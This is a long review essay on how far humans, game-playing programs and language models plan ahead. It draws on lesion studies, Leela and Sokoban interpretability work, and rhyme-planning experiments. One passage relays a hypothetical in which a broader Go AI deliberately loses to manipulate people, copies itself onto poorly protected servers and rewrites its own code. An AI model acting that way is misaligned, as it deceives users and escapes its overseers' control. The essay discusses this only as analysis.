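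Standard tests can miss the problem because, as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains, they rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. The errands study therefore separates working out what to do from keeping to a plan while doing other things. A later experiment by Emmanuelle Volle and colleagues supports the distinction. They asked 45 patients with brain damage to press a key every 30 seconds while working on another task. The eight patients with damage to area 10, at the very front of the brain, pressed once every 48 seconds, while the others pressed every 32 seconds. The eight performed normally on control tasks that didn't involve time. A study in the abstracts of the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* also found that patients with left frontal damage failed a version of the Six Elements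 Test by breaking its rules, although their strategy was sound.

A patient like this might know that the baker closes at noon, want the bread, and still not go. She has the forecast and the preference that Yudkowsky's definition requires, but they don't determine what she does.

Other patients seem to have trouble producing the plan. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect who could no longer work effectively after surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He had an IQ of 125 and kept the basic skills of his profession. Goel and Grafman argued that he could add detail to an idea but couldn't move from it to a different kind of idea. This is only one patient, but such a problem would seriously impair cross-domain planning, where the next step often comes from an unrelated domain.

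Grammar seems to matter less, at least for some kinds of reasoning. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people with brain damage who had severe trouble understanding and producing grammatical sentences. Two of them made almost no mistakes on some arithmetic problems, including three-figure subtractions with negative answers. But arithmetic is a single domain, so language might still help people combine several domains.

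### Whether the brain has a general planner

In 2000 John Duncan and Adrian Owen reported that hard tasks of very different kinds, from perception to working memory, activate the same regions of the brain, mainly in the frontal and parietal cortex. Duncan thinks that these "multiple-demand" regions program the rest of the brain to carry out tasks that aren't automatic. If so, people might plan across domains with a single general-purpose planner.

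A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so brain scans can't establish that the region is necessary. For example, scans often show activity on both sides of the brain when people use language. But in a series of more than 1,200 people who had lost language abilities after damage to one side, only 4% had the damage on the right.

Studies of brain damage give limited support to the idea of a general planner. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 80 patients and found that those with more damage to multiple-demand regions scored lower, even after allowing for total damage. But among the 44 patients with damage only in the frontal lobes, the relationship was no longer significant after allowing for frontal damage outside the multiple-demand regions. The study also tested intelligence rather than planning, and the errands patients had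 done well on intelligence tests.

Different parts of the frontal lobes also seem to do different jobs. In one reaction-time task, patients with damage to the upper middle part took 821 milliseconds on average to respond, compared with 607 for healthy people. Patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes were not significantly slower than healthy people.

Damage to the right frontal lobe can make it harder to find a new strategy. In the Hayling test, people hear a sentence with its last word missing, such as "The ship sank very close to the...", and must finish it with an unrelated word. Healthy people soon learn to choose a word before they hear the sentence, often by looking round the room for an object. In a study of 90 patients, those with damage to the outer part of the right frontal lobe rarely used such strategies, and their error score was more than three times that of healthy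 people.

Shallice and Cipolotti conclude that the multiple-demand network consists of specialised subsystems that work together. This seems more likely than a single planner, and it fits Yudkowsky's point about cats, that a whole can do what none of its parts can. But the scans are evidence against a separate planner for each domain, since many kinds of task draw on the same regions.

### Amnesia and imagined futures

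In everyday speech, imagining something usually means picturing it. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. *From memory to prospection* reports that some of them could imagine only the sky. The patients mainly struggled to fit the parts of a scene together in one space. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites two other research groups that found similar problems.

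Earlier observations had also suggested that amnesic patients have trouble thinking about their own futures. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that HM, the best-known of these patients, answered "whatever is beneficial" when asked what he would do the next day. Another patient, KC, seemed unable to imagine his personal future at all, but his brain damage was widespread, so hippocampal damage may not have been the cause.

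*Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) discusses two patients, P01 and Jon, who don't fit the pattern. Each had lost half the volume of the hippocampus on both sides and had severe memory problems, but could imagine future events normally. Scans showed activity in their remaining hippocampal tissue, which may have been enough for the task. Researchers disagree about a third patient, HC. *From memory to prospection* describes her as unable to generate future events, while another paper is titled *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*.

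Kunčická and colleagues say that damage to memory for personal events almost always comes with deficits in planning for the future. But the experiments on imagined scenes asked patients to describe an event, not to make a choice. In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues asked KC to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. His choices were consistent, and he discounted the later sums about as steeply as healthy people do, even though he couldn't imagine how he would use the money.

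Amnesic patients can also reason about events that never happened. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients with hippocampal damage to work out how things might have turned out differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people. They could take an episode apart, add new elements and reorder events, but they tended to avoid alternatives that required them to picture a place.

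This evidence suggests that a person can take the future into account without being able to picture herself in it. It doesn't show that such patients could organise a dinner party, because they would soon forget whom they had invited.

### Planning without mental pictures

Some people with normal memories cannot voluntarily form mental pictures. Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015, and estimates suggest that 3% or 4% of people have it to some degree. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, people with the condition reported that their memories and the future events they imagined were less vivid than other people's.

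Lacking mental images seems to make little difference to planning, at least on a laboratory puzzle. Researchers compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia with 20 people of similar age and IQ who had typical imagery. In one task, participants had to work out how many moves it would take to turn one arrangement of balls into another, without moving any. As the number of moves increased, the groups differed in how long they took, but they were equally accurate.

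This is a small study of a single domain. It also leaves open whether aphantasic people's brains use picture-like information that they don't experience as a picture. Even if they do, the experience itself isn't necessary for planning several moves ahead.

These findings support a look-ahead test that doesn't require mental pictures, coherent scenes or a sense of living through the event. Knowing that the bakery closes at noon is enough if it makes someone leave at eleven. A vivid picture isn't enough, since people can daydream about a beach without doing anything to get there. The test also has to establish that the forecast influences the person when they act, because the patients given errands show that a forecast made an hour earlier may no longer have any influence.

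### How far ahead people look

Everyday plans are hard to measure, so researchers have mostly studied board games. Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of how far ahead players look, while many laboratory puzzles are too simple for anyone to look very far ahead. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced a game of intermediate complexity. Players take turns placing tokens on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but an empty board allows more than 45 million sequences of five moves (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32), and players can consider only a tiny fraction of them.

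The researchers built a computer model that approximates how they thought people choose moves. It scores positions by features such as three tokens in a row, explores the most promising moves first and drops those that look bad. By fitting the model to a person's moves, the researchers estimated how many moves ahead that person was looking. They also checked the model against players' response times and eye movements.

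Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* and found that people looked further ahead as they became better at the game. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, says in Medical Xpress (2023) that even a fairly modest amount of practice produced an improvement.

The result bears on what *Searching for answers* (2023) calls an important debate, an old one about whether experts look further ahead or just recognise good moves. In this game, experts looked further ahead and also remembered features of the board more accurately, which suggests they were better at recognition too. This seems to count against the view, which some people hold, that working out consequences is the mark of a novice because experts see the right move immediately. The estimates of depth depend on the model being right, since nobody can observe the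 search directly. Ma adds that researchers still need to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

### Routine, imitation and rules

Everyday life often doesn't require people to search through possible actions. In Norman and Shallice's 1986 theory, familiar surroundings trigger familiar actions, and a supervisory system takes over when these aren't enough. Some patients with frontal damage act as if they had only the routine responses. One might start dealing from a pack of cards on the table, even though the doctor has asked for something else. Healthy people have the same responses, but in experiments they can usually override a habit if they have time.

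People also copy each other without working out what each action does. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that the useless steps could be seen to be useless, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, while the children mostly copied them. Copying every step can be sensible for a child, because adults often have reasons that a child can't see. But a child who does this isn't choosing each step for its predicted result.

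Yudkowsky accepts that people are very imperfect consequentialists. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that they contain "fragments of consequentialism", and that what they do works only to the extent that these fragments add up to an approximation of consequentialism. He points out that a person who gets food in one environment also gets food in a different one, so something in her must be searching for actions that lead to food. This is the same-end test, and a cat can pass it by using what it learned from earlier hunts. Yudkowsky's example of space travel is better, because natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at it.

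Ngo held at one point that emotions and rewards, deeply ingrained by evolution, drive people to pursue goals. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition, which requires a preference but not a particular source for it. For example, a person can want food because they are hungry, and choose to go to the supermarket because they predict they can get food there.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree more about rules. Ngo suggested that a mind could as plausibly have the rough goal of obedience as the goal of making paperclips. Yudkowsky asked why, if rules work as well as pursuing outcomes, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a rulebook that produced this behaviour without forecasting would need a vast number of rules. Ngo agreed that this makes forecasting valuable and that his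 first wording had been "far too general". He made the narrower claim that broad goals about outcomes aren't clearly more natural than broad goals about following rules.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that rules are a poor substitute for planning, but people can still have rules as goals. Someone who thinks she must keep her promises may plan carefully to keep one, for example by booking an earlier train in case the later one is cancelled. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who commented on the debate, gave a reason to value rules: people who follow them are easier to predict and therefore to trust. He thought this was worth some loss of competence.

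Ngo also argued that growing up in different cultures can make people much more or less consequentialist, though he offered no measurements. Yudkowsky replied that departures from consequentialism start to fade in the most capable people, citing the mathematician John von Neumann. One mathematician is weak evidence, and the architect with an IQ of 125 shows that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good planning, at least after brain damage.

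## Game-playing programs: search that is built in and search that is learned

An ordinary chess program looks ahead because a programmer wrote a search into it. The best-known programs for Go and chess combine this kind of search with a neural network, which learns through training what to compute.

### How a tree search chooses a move

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, as do its successor AlphaZero and a similar chess program, Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search works in Leela. The network outputs a "policy", which gives each legal move a probability, and a "value", which estimates how the game will end from a given position. The search uses both to decide which moves to examine further, and the program plays the move it has examined most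 often.

Suppose the program is choosing between capturing a pawn and sacrificing a knight. The policy gives the capture 0.7 and the sacrifice 0.3. On each visit, a simplified version of the search examines the move with the highest

Q + P × √N / (1 + n).

Here P is the move's policy probability and n is the number of times the search has visited the move. Q is the average value found on those visits, or 0 if there haven't been any, and N is one more than the total number of visits to both moves. Q favours moves that have turned out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

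When the search first visits a move, the network estimates the value of the resulting position. Later visits reach positions after the opponent's reply. The capture looks good at first, with a value of 0.6, but the opponent can then trap the program's queen, which lowers the value to 0.2. The sacrifice looks poor at first, with a value of 0.4, because it loses a knight, but taking the knight leaves the opponent open to a winning attack, which raises the value to 0.9.

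| Visit | Capture's score | Sacrifice's score | Move examined | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Capture | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.42 | Capture | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Capture | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Capture | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | Sacrifice | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | Sacrifice | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.91 | Sacrifice | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Sacrifice | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.96 | Sacrifice | 0.9 |

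If the search stops after nine visits, the program plays the sacrifice, although the policy gave the capture a higher probability. Real searches make far more visits and go much deeper.

The search also provides the training data. Training adjusts Leela's policy towards each move's share of the visits, here 4/9 for the capture and 5/9 for the sacrifice, and adjusts the value towards the result of the game. In similar positions, the policy will then give sacrifices a higher probability before any search begins. Some of the search's results therefore become stored responses, like a grandmaster's memorised opening.

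A program like this passes the look-ahead test, because it represents positions that haven't occurred and those positions affect its choice. But the value output is more like a stored score, since it estimates the result without working out how the game will get there. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, a blog post by faul sname (2023), describes the program as an "adaptation executor" attached to a consequentialist. An adaptation executor is roughly what Yudkowsky calls a pseudo-consequentialist. The combination still fits Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist, because the program chooses by comparing predicted results. Human players also have to stop calculating at some point and rely on their impression of a position.

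The outcome test shows how much the program depends on its stored values. Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If a tournament made a draw worth as much as a win, a programmer could add those two probabilities, and the search could choose differently on the next move. If the new goal were to move the king to the far corner, the value output would be useless, and the program could take into account only the positions its search reached.

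In Go and chess, the search can use the exact rules of the game. Other programs have to learn a model of what their actions do, and DeepMind's MuZero runs a tree search on a learned model. Yudkowsky points out a risk of searching with a learned model (Alexander and Yudkowsky). If a Minecraft program searches with a network that predicts the game, and the network wrongly predicts that some odd action will kill a dragon, the search will tend to find that action because it selects for the best predicted result. He expects training to remove such errors as long as the program keeps playing in the same conditions.

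### AlphaGo and the Pong player

Yudkowsky told Alexander that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of how they work. This seems right, since people do much from habit or by copying others, while AlphaGo searches before every move. But he also called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist", because all its forecasts and preferences are about Go.

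On Arbital, he gives an example of a game-player that may not be a consequentialist: a program that has learned Pong, the video game in which a paddle hits a ball, by reinforcement. It might have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle somewhere else, and might just repeat what won before. Its moves would then suit Pong as a spider's web suits catching flies. If someone swapped the up and down controls, the program would move the paddle away from the ball until it had lost enough points to change its responses.

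Yudkowsky says only that the Pong player might work this way. Researchers call this kind of training model-free because nobody gives the network a model of the game or a search procedure. The label describes only the training, so the network may still have learned to forecast.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind reported that networks trained this way showed three signs of planning: they coped with new puzzles, learned from fairly little data and did better when they had extra time to compute before moving. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same signs, so other researchers began to look inside such networks.

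In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search. The network then chooses each move in a single pass, but it still reaches a rating of more than 2600 on the website Lichess. They used about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows.

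The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed board into the network while it processed the original. Doing this for the square where White's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the change or the first move, produced an average fall of only 0.55. A simple decoder could also identify White's second move from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

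These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and that this representation affects its choice. They don't show that the network compares several lines of play, as a tree search does, because Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line in each puzzle. They also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later identified more parts of the same network that contribute to look-ahead.

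Sandmann and his co-authors found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, it chose the right move at an earlier layer but a different one at the end. Of these puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

The network seemed to look ahead in these puzzles too. A decoder could read White's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The most likely explanation is that the network has learned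 a preference for safe play, which helps in ordinary games but sometimes overrides what look-ahead has found. Similarly, overtrained rats knew what the lever produced but pressed it from habit.

A hand-written search can correct this, because in 97% of these puzzles the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose. Leela finds many of the right moves when it has enough time to search.

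The result also qualifies an argument Yudkowsky makes on Arbital. He says we might describe a weak chess program as trying to control the centre, but once a program is far better than any human, no such description predicts its moves better than "it plays what wins". Leela's network without search hasn't reached that point, since "it prefers safe moves" predicts some of its mistakes.

### Reading and editing a plan in Sokoban

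The most complete evidence of learned planning comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was the kind Guez had introduced. It had three layers and ran three rounds of computation before each move. It learned from 250 million moves, without a model or a search procedure.

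Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they guessed that the network would represent two facts about the future of each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers recorded 3,000 games and labelled every square at every moment with what happened there later. They trained simple decoders to predict each square's labels from the 32 numbers that represent one layer's activity at that square. These decoders did far better than decoders given only the board, so the network must have computed part of the prediction itself. Adding the activity of neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network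 stores a square's future at the square itself.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network sometimes extended routes forwards from a box and sometimes backwards from a target, and it could extend several at once. Working backwards from a target is a form of backward chaining, which nobody had programmed into the network.

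The network also seemed to reject bad plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, it replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. This is the weakest part of the evidence because it depends on individual examples in levels the researchers designed. But a network that only followed the most obvious route would be unlikely to change its plan before the player moved.

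Extra time improved the network's plans. The researchers gave the network 15 more rounds of computation by forcing the player to stand still for five moves. Across 1,000 games, the decoded plans predicted the player's later moves steadily better as the extra rounds went on. The researchers also tested versions of the network saved at different points in training, and found that extra time reliably helped it solve more levels only once the decoders could read its plans well. In 2024 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had also found that networks of this kind did better with extra time, but without decoded plans it was harder to tell how the networks used it.

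Finally, the researchers edited the plans. They designed levels that the network could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the decoder's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the square where the long route began. An edit counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns. They used 200 levels in which the edit was meant to change where the player walked and 200 in which it was meant to change where the player pushed a box.

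| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The edit supplied only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. No experiment has made a comparable edit in a rat at a fork in a maze. The evidence that the network passes the look-ahead test is better than the evidence for any rat, so it's reasonable to call the network a consequentialist about Sokoban.

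Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case. The network's activity has the same grid layout as the board, which probably makes plans easier to form and to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. But their result shows that model-free training can produce a planner, so we can't conclude from the Pong player's model-free training alone that it forecasts nothing.

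### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. They also proved that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices, whereas Jenner and Bush had to look inside their networks.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose at random.

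The agent receives a goal, which is a series of steps such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also consist of two alternative series, and the agent succeeds if it completes either one. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

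Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate that the outsider recovers. The theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1. If *n* is 2, the error could be as large as 0.68, so the estimate is almost worthless. The error is at most about 0.07 if *n* is 101, and about 0.007 if *n* is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

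The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot uses a lift button that works 70% of the time, and we want to infer that number from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot steps left or right, then presses the button ten times. It succeeds if it stepped left and the button works at most *r* times, or if it stepped right and the button works more than *r* times. A perfect robot steps in whichever direction makes success more likely.

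When *r* is 6, the left-hand bet has a probability of 0.35, so the robot steps right. When *r* is 7, the probability is 0.62, so it steps left. We can work out from this switch alone that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More presses would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If we do the same for every action in every state, we recover the whole model.

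The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only has to reach goals on its next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent, even if it is perfect. To choose the better of two buttons, it has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

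The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random. Even a controller that did the same thing in every state could qualify as a model. Their own theorem is a clear improvement because the model it recovers can predict what would happen if someone acted differently.

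As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every goal and situation and writes the answers in an enormous table. A machine that only looks up the answers would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the model from its choices. But, like the thermostat, it wouldn't forecast anything when it acted.

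*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the difference between having a model and planning with it even clearer. It extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is less than one half. In the proof for partially observed environments, the agent chooses a bet on its first step and then moves at random. This is as good as any other strategy, because random movement will eventually produce all the button presses and there is no deadline. The agent needs accurate probabilities to choose the right bet, but it doesn't need to plan a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

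### Why looking further ahead doesn't widen the domain

The word "general" in the theorem refers to many goals in one environment. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions for very deep goals in a world containing only Sokoban. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to reach new goals in a familiar one.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Go. He imagines a program that has no clever network but runs on an impossibly fast computer and searches just enough to play about as well as AlphaGo. He says this program would be more purely consequentialist than AlphaGo, but over the same narrow domain.

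He also gave Alexander examples of what a broader consequentialist about Go might do without any specific training. It might play badly against people to keep them playing and win more games. It might copy itself onto poorly protected servers to play there too, or rewrite its own code and test whether the new version won more often.

These plans don't have to be long. Deliberately losing one game to win ten more takes two steps, and AlphaGo can look much further ahead than that. It can't make this plan because its search contains only Go positions and moves, and the plan depends on what makes people want another game. A person who sells a bicycle to pay for a train ticket also plans only two steps ahead, but her plan crosses domains, and she may be able to make it even if she is bad at chess. Planning far ahead and planning across domains are therefore separate abilities, and evidence of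 one isn't evidence of the other.

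## Language models writing text: planning within one answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Programmers don't write a search into this process, as they do for chess. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may have chosen the rhyme in advance, or it may have found one only when it reached the end of the line.

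Yudkowsky told Alexander that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was as far as he knew "far less consequentialist than a human". This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2 seemed to pursue the goal of imitating text very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-2 very probably doesn't check possible paths to a preferred outcome, though nobody knew what went on inside it. He did call GPT-2's training process "sort of consequentialist", much as Kenton's definition counts a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers.

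In the 2021 debate, Ngo asked whether writing a poem line by line is a central example of planning, since the poet may plan only a few words ahead and still produce a long and very good poem. Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at a search, and that the danger comes from how strong the search is, not from how the planning works. Ngo still thought that a search should consider many possibilities, while a poet may consider only a couple.

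By the look-ahead test, this poet plans only a few words at a time, not the whole poem. Many such short-range choices can still produce a good poem, just as the bees' local adjustments produce a regular comb. A poem's quality is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead its author planned, so researchers have had to examine the models' internal activity instead.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. One began with a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

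The researchers changed these features to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, a couplet about moonlight ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, injecting "green" worked only at the line break.

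The changes affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. The model wrote "like a starving" before "rabbit" and "a powerful" before "habit", so it was working back from the ending to words that would lead there. This is good evidence that a language model can pass the look-ahead test within a line of verse, though it is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model.

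### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. They define latent planning as planning that a model doesn't write down, and they set two conditions for it. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a later word or idea causes it to produce that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that makes the word fit.

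Their example of meeting only the first condition is a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the simplest task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. When "an" was correct, the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a", and among the models in between, larger ones did better. Not knowing the answer doesn't explain the failures,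 because in a similar task the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Features for "accountant" were often active before the models wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models chose "an" less often. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed made it choose "an" much more often, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when the right article was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

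Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the representation of "accountant" favours "an" directly, just because the two representations happen to be similar. When they froze the model's other features so that only this direct influence remained, the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single chunk. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they also found planning.

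The models meet both conditions here, but this is a modest kind of planning. A person who says "an" before "accountant" has already chosen the noun and is making the article agree with it, not using the article as a means of getting to the noun. The carrot couplet is closer to means-end planning, because the comparison makes "rabbit" a sensible ending.

In couplets, the Qwen models seldom planned that far ahead. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end. When the researchers altered the sound stored there, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

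To test the second, the researchers took the line a model had written under this influence and the line it had written without it, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model finish both lines while they continued to push it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the first line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily when finishing that line, but it did equally well with both. In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had a feature for a particular word shortly before it was due, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night".

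Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn how to prepare for it, which works differently for articles and for rhymes. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more.

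The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as the second-smallest Qwen model, which always wrote "a". This is only indirect evidence for Yudkowsky's verdict, because the experiments didn't include GPT-2.

### Where the plan is

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found more planning in small models. The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference in a model's activity between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in the other. They then added this difference, slightly enlarged, to the model's activity at a single point near the end of a new first line. Before this change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring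 above bathed in a golden light".

They also tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, though nothing in the remaining text showed that the line was supposed to rhyme. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with extra training to follow instructions.

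This result is compatible with the Qwen result because the tests measured different things. Maar and colleagues compared the models with chance, so even a little preparation would count, and a phrase like "in a golden" just before the end of the line might be enough. They also examined one model's mechanism closely and found that the components carrying the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore compatible with planning that covers the last few words and rarely the whole line.

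Where the researchers intervened also matters. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but that word sets the rhyme. Changing the activity there may have the same effect as replacing "wing" with "sight". A model with no plan would then end its line differently, because it would have a different sound to match when it reached the last word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. They replaced the model's activity at one of these points with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, then checked which rhyme the model produced. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, doing this at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept using the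 last word throughout. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was very large.

Even in Gemma, the experiment shows only that the model had moved the rhyme to the line break and used it from there. It might have stored the sound without choosing a word. The evidence from Claude is better on this point, because when researchers injected particular words, the rest of the line changed to fit them.

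### Information that is there and information the model uses

In the models where copying had no effect, Ma and Rui could often still read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break using a probe, a simple decoder trained to predict the rhyming word. In all three model families they tested, probes at the line break worked better in larger models. But most of the models used information from somewhere else to produce the rhyme.

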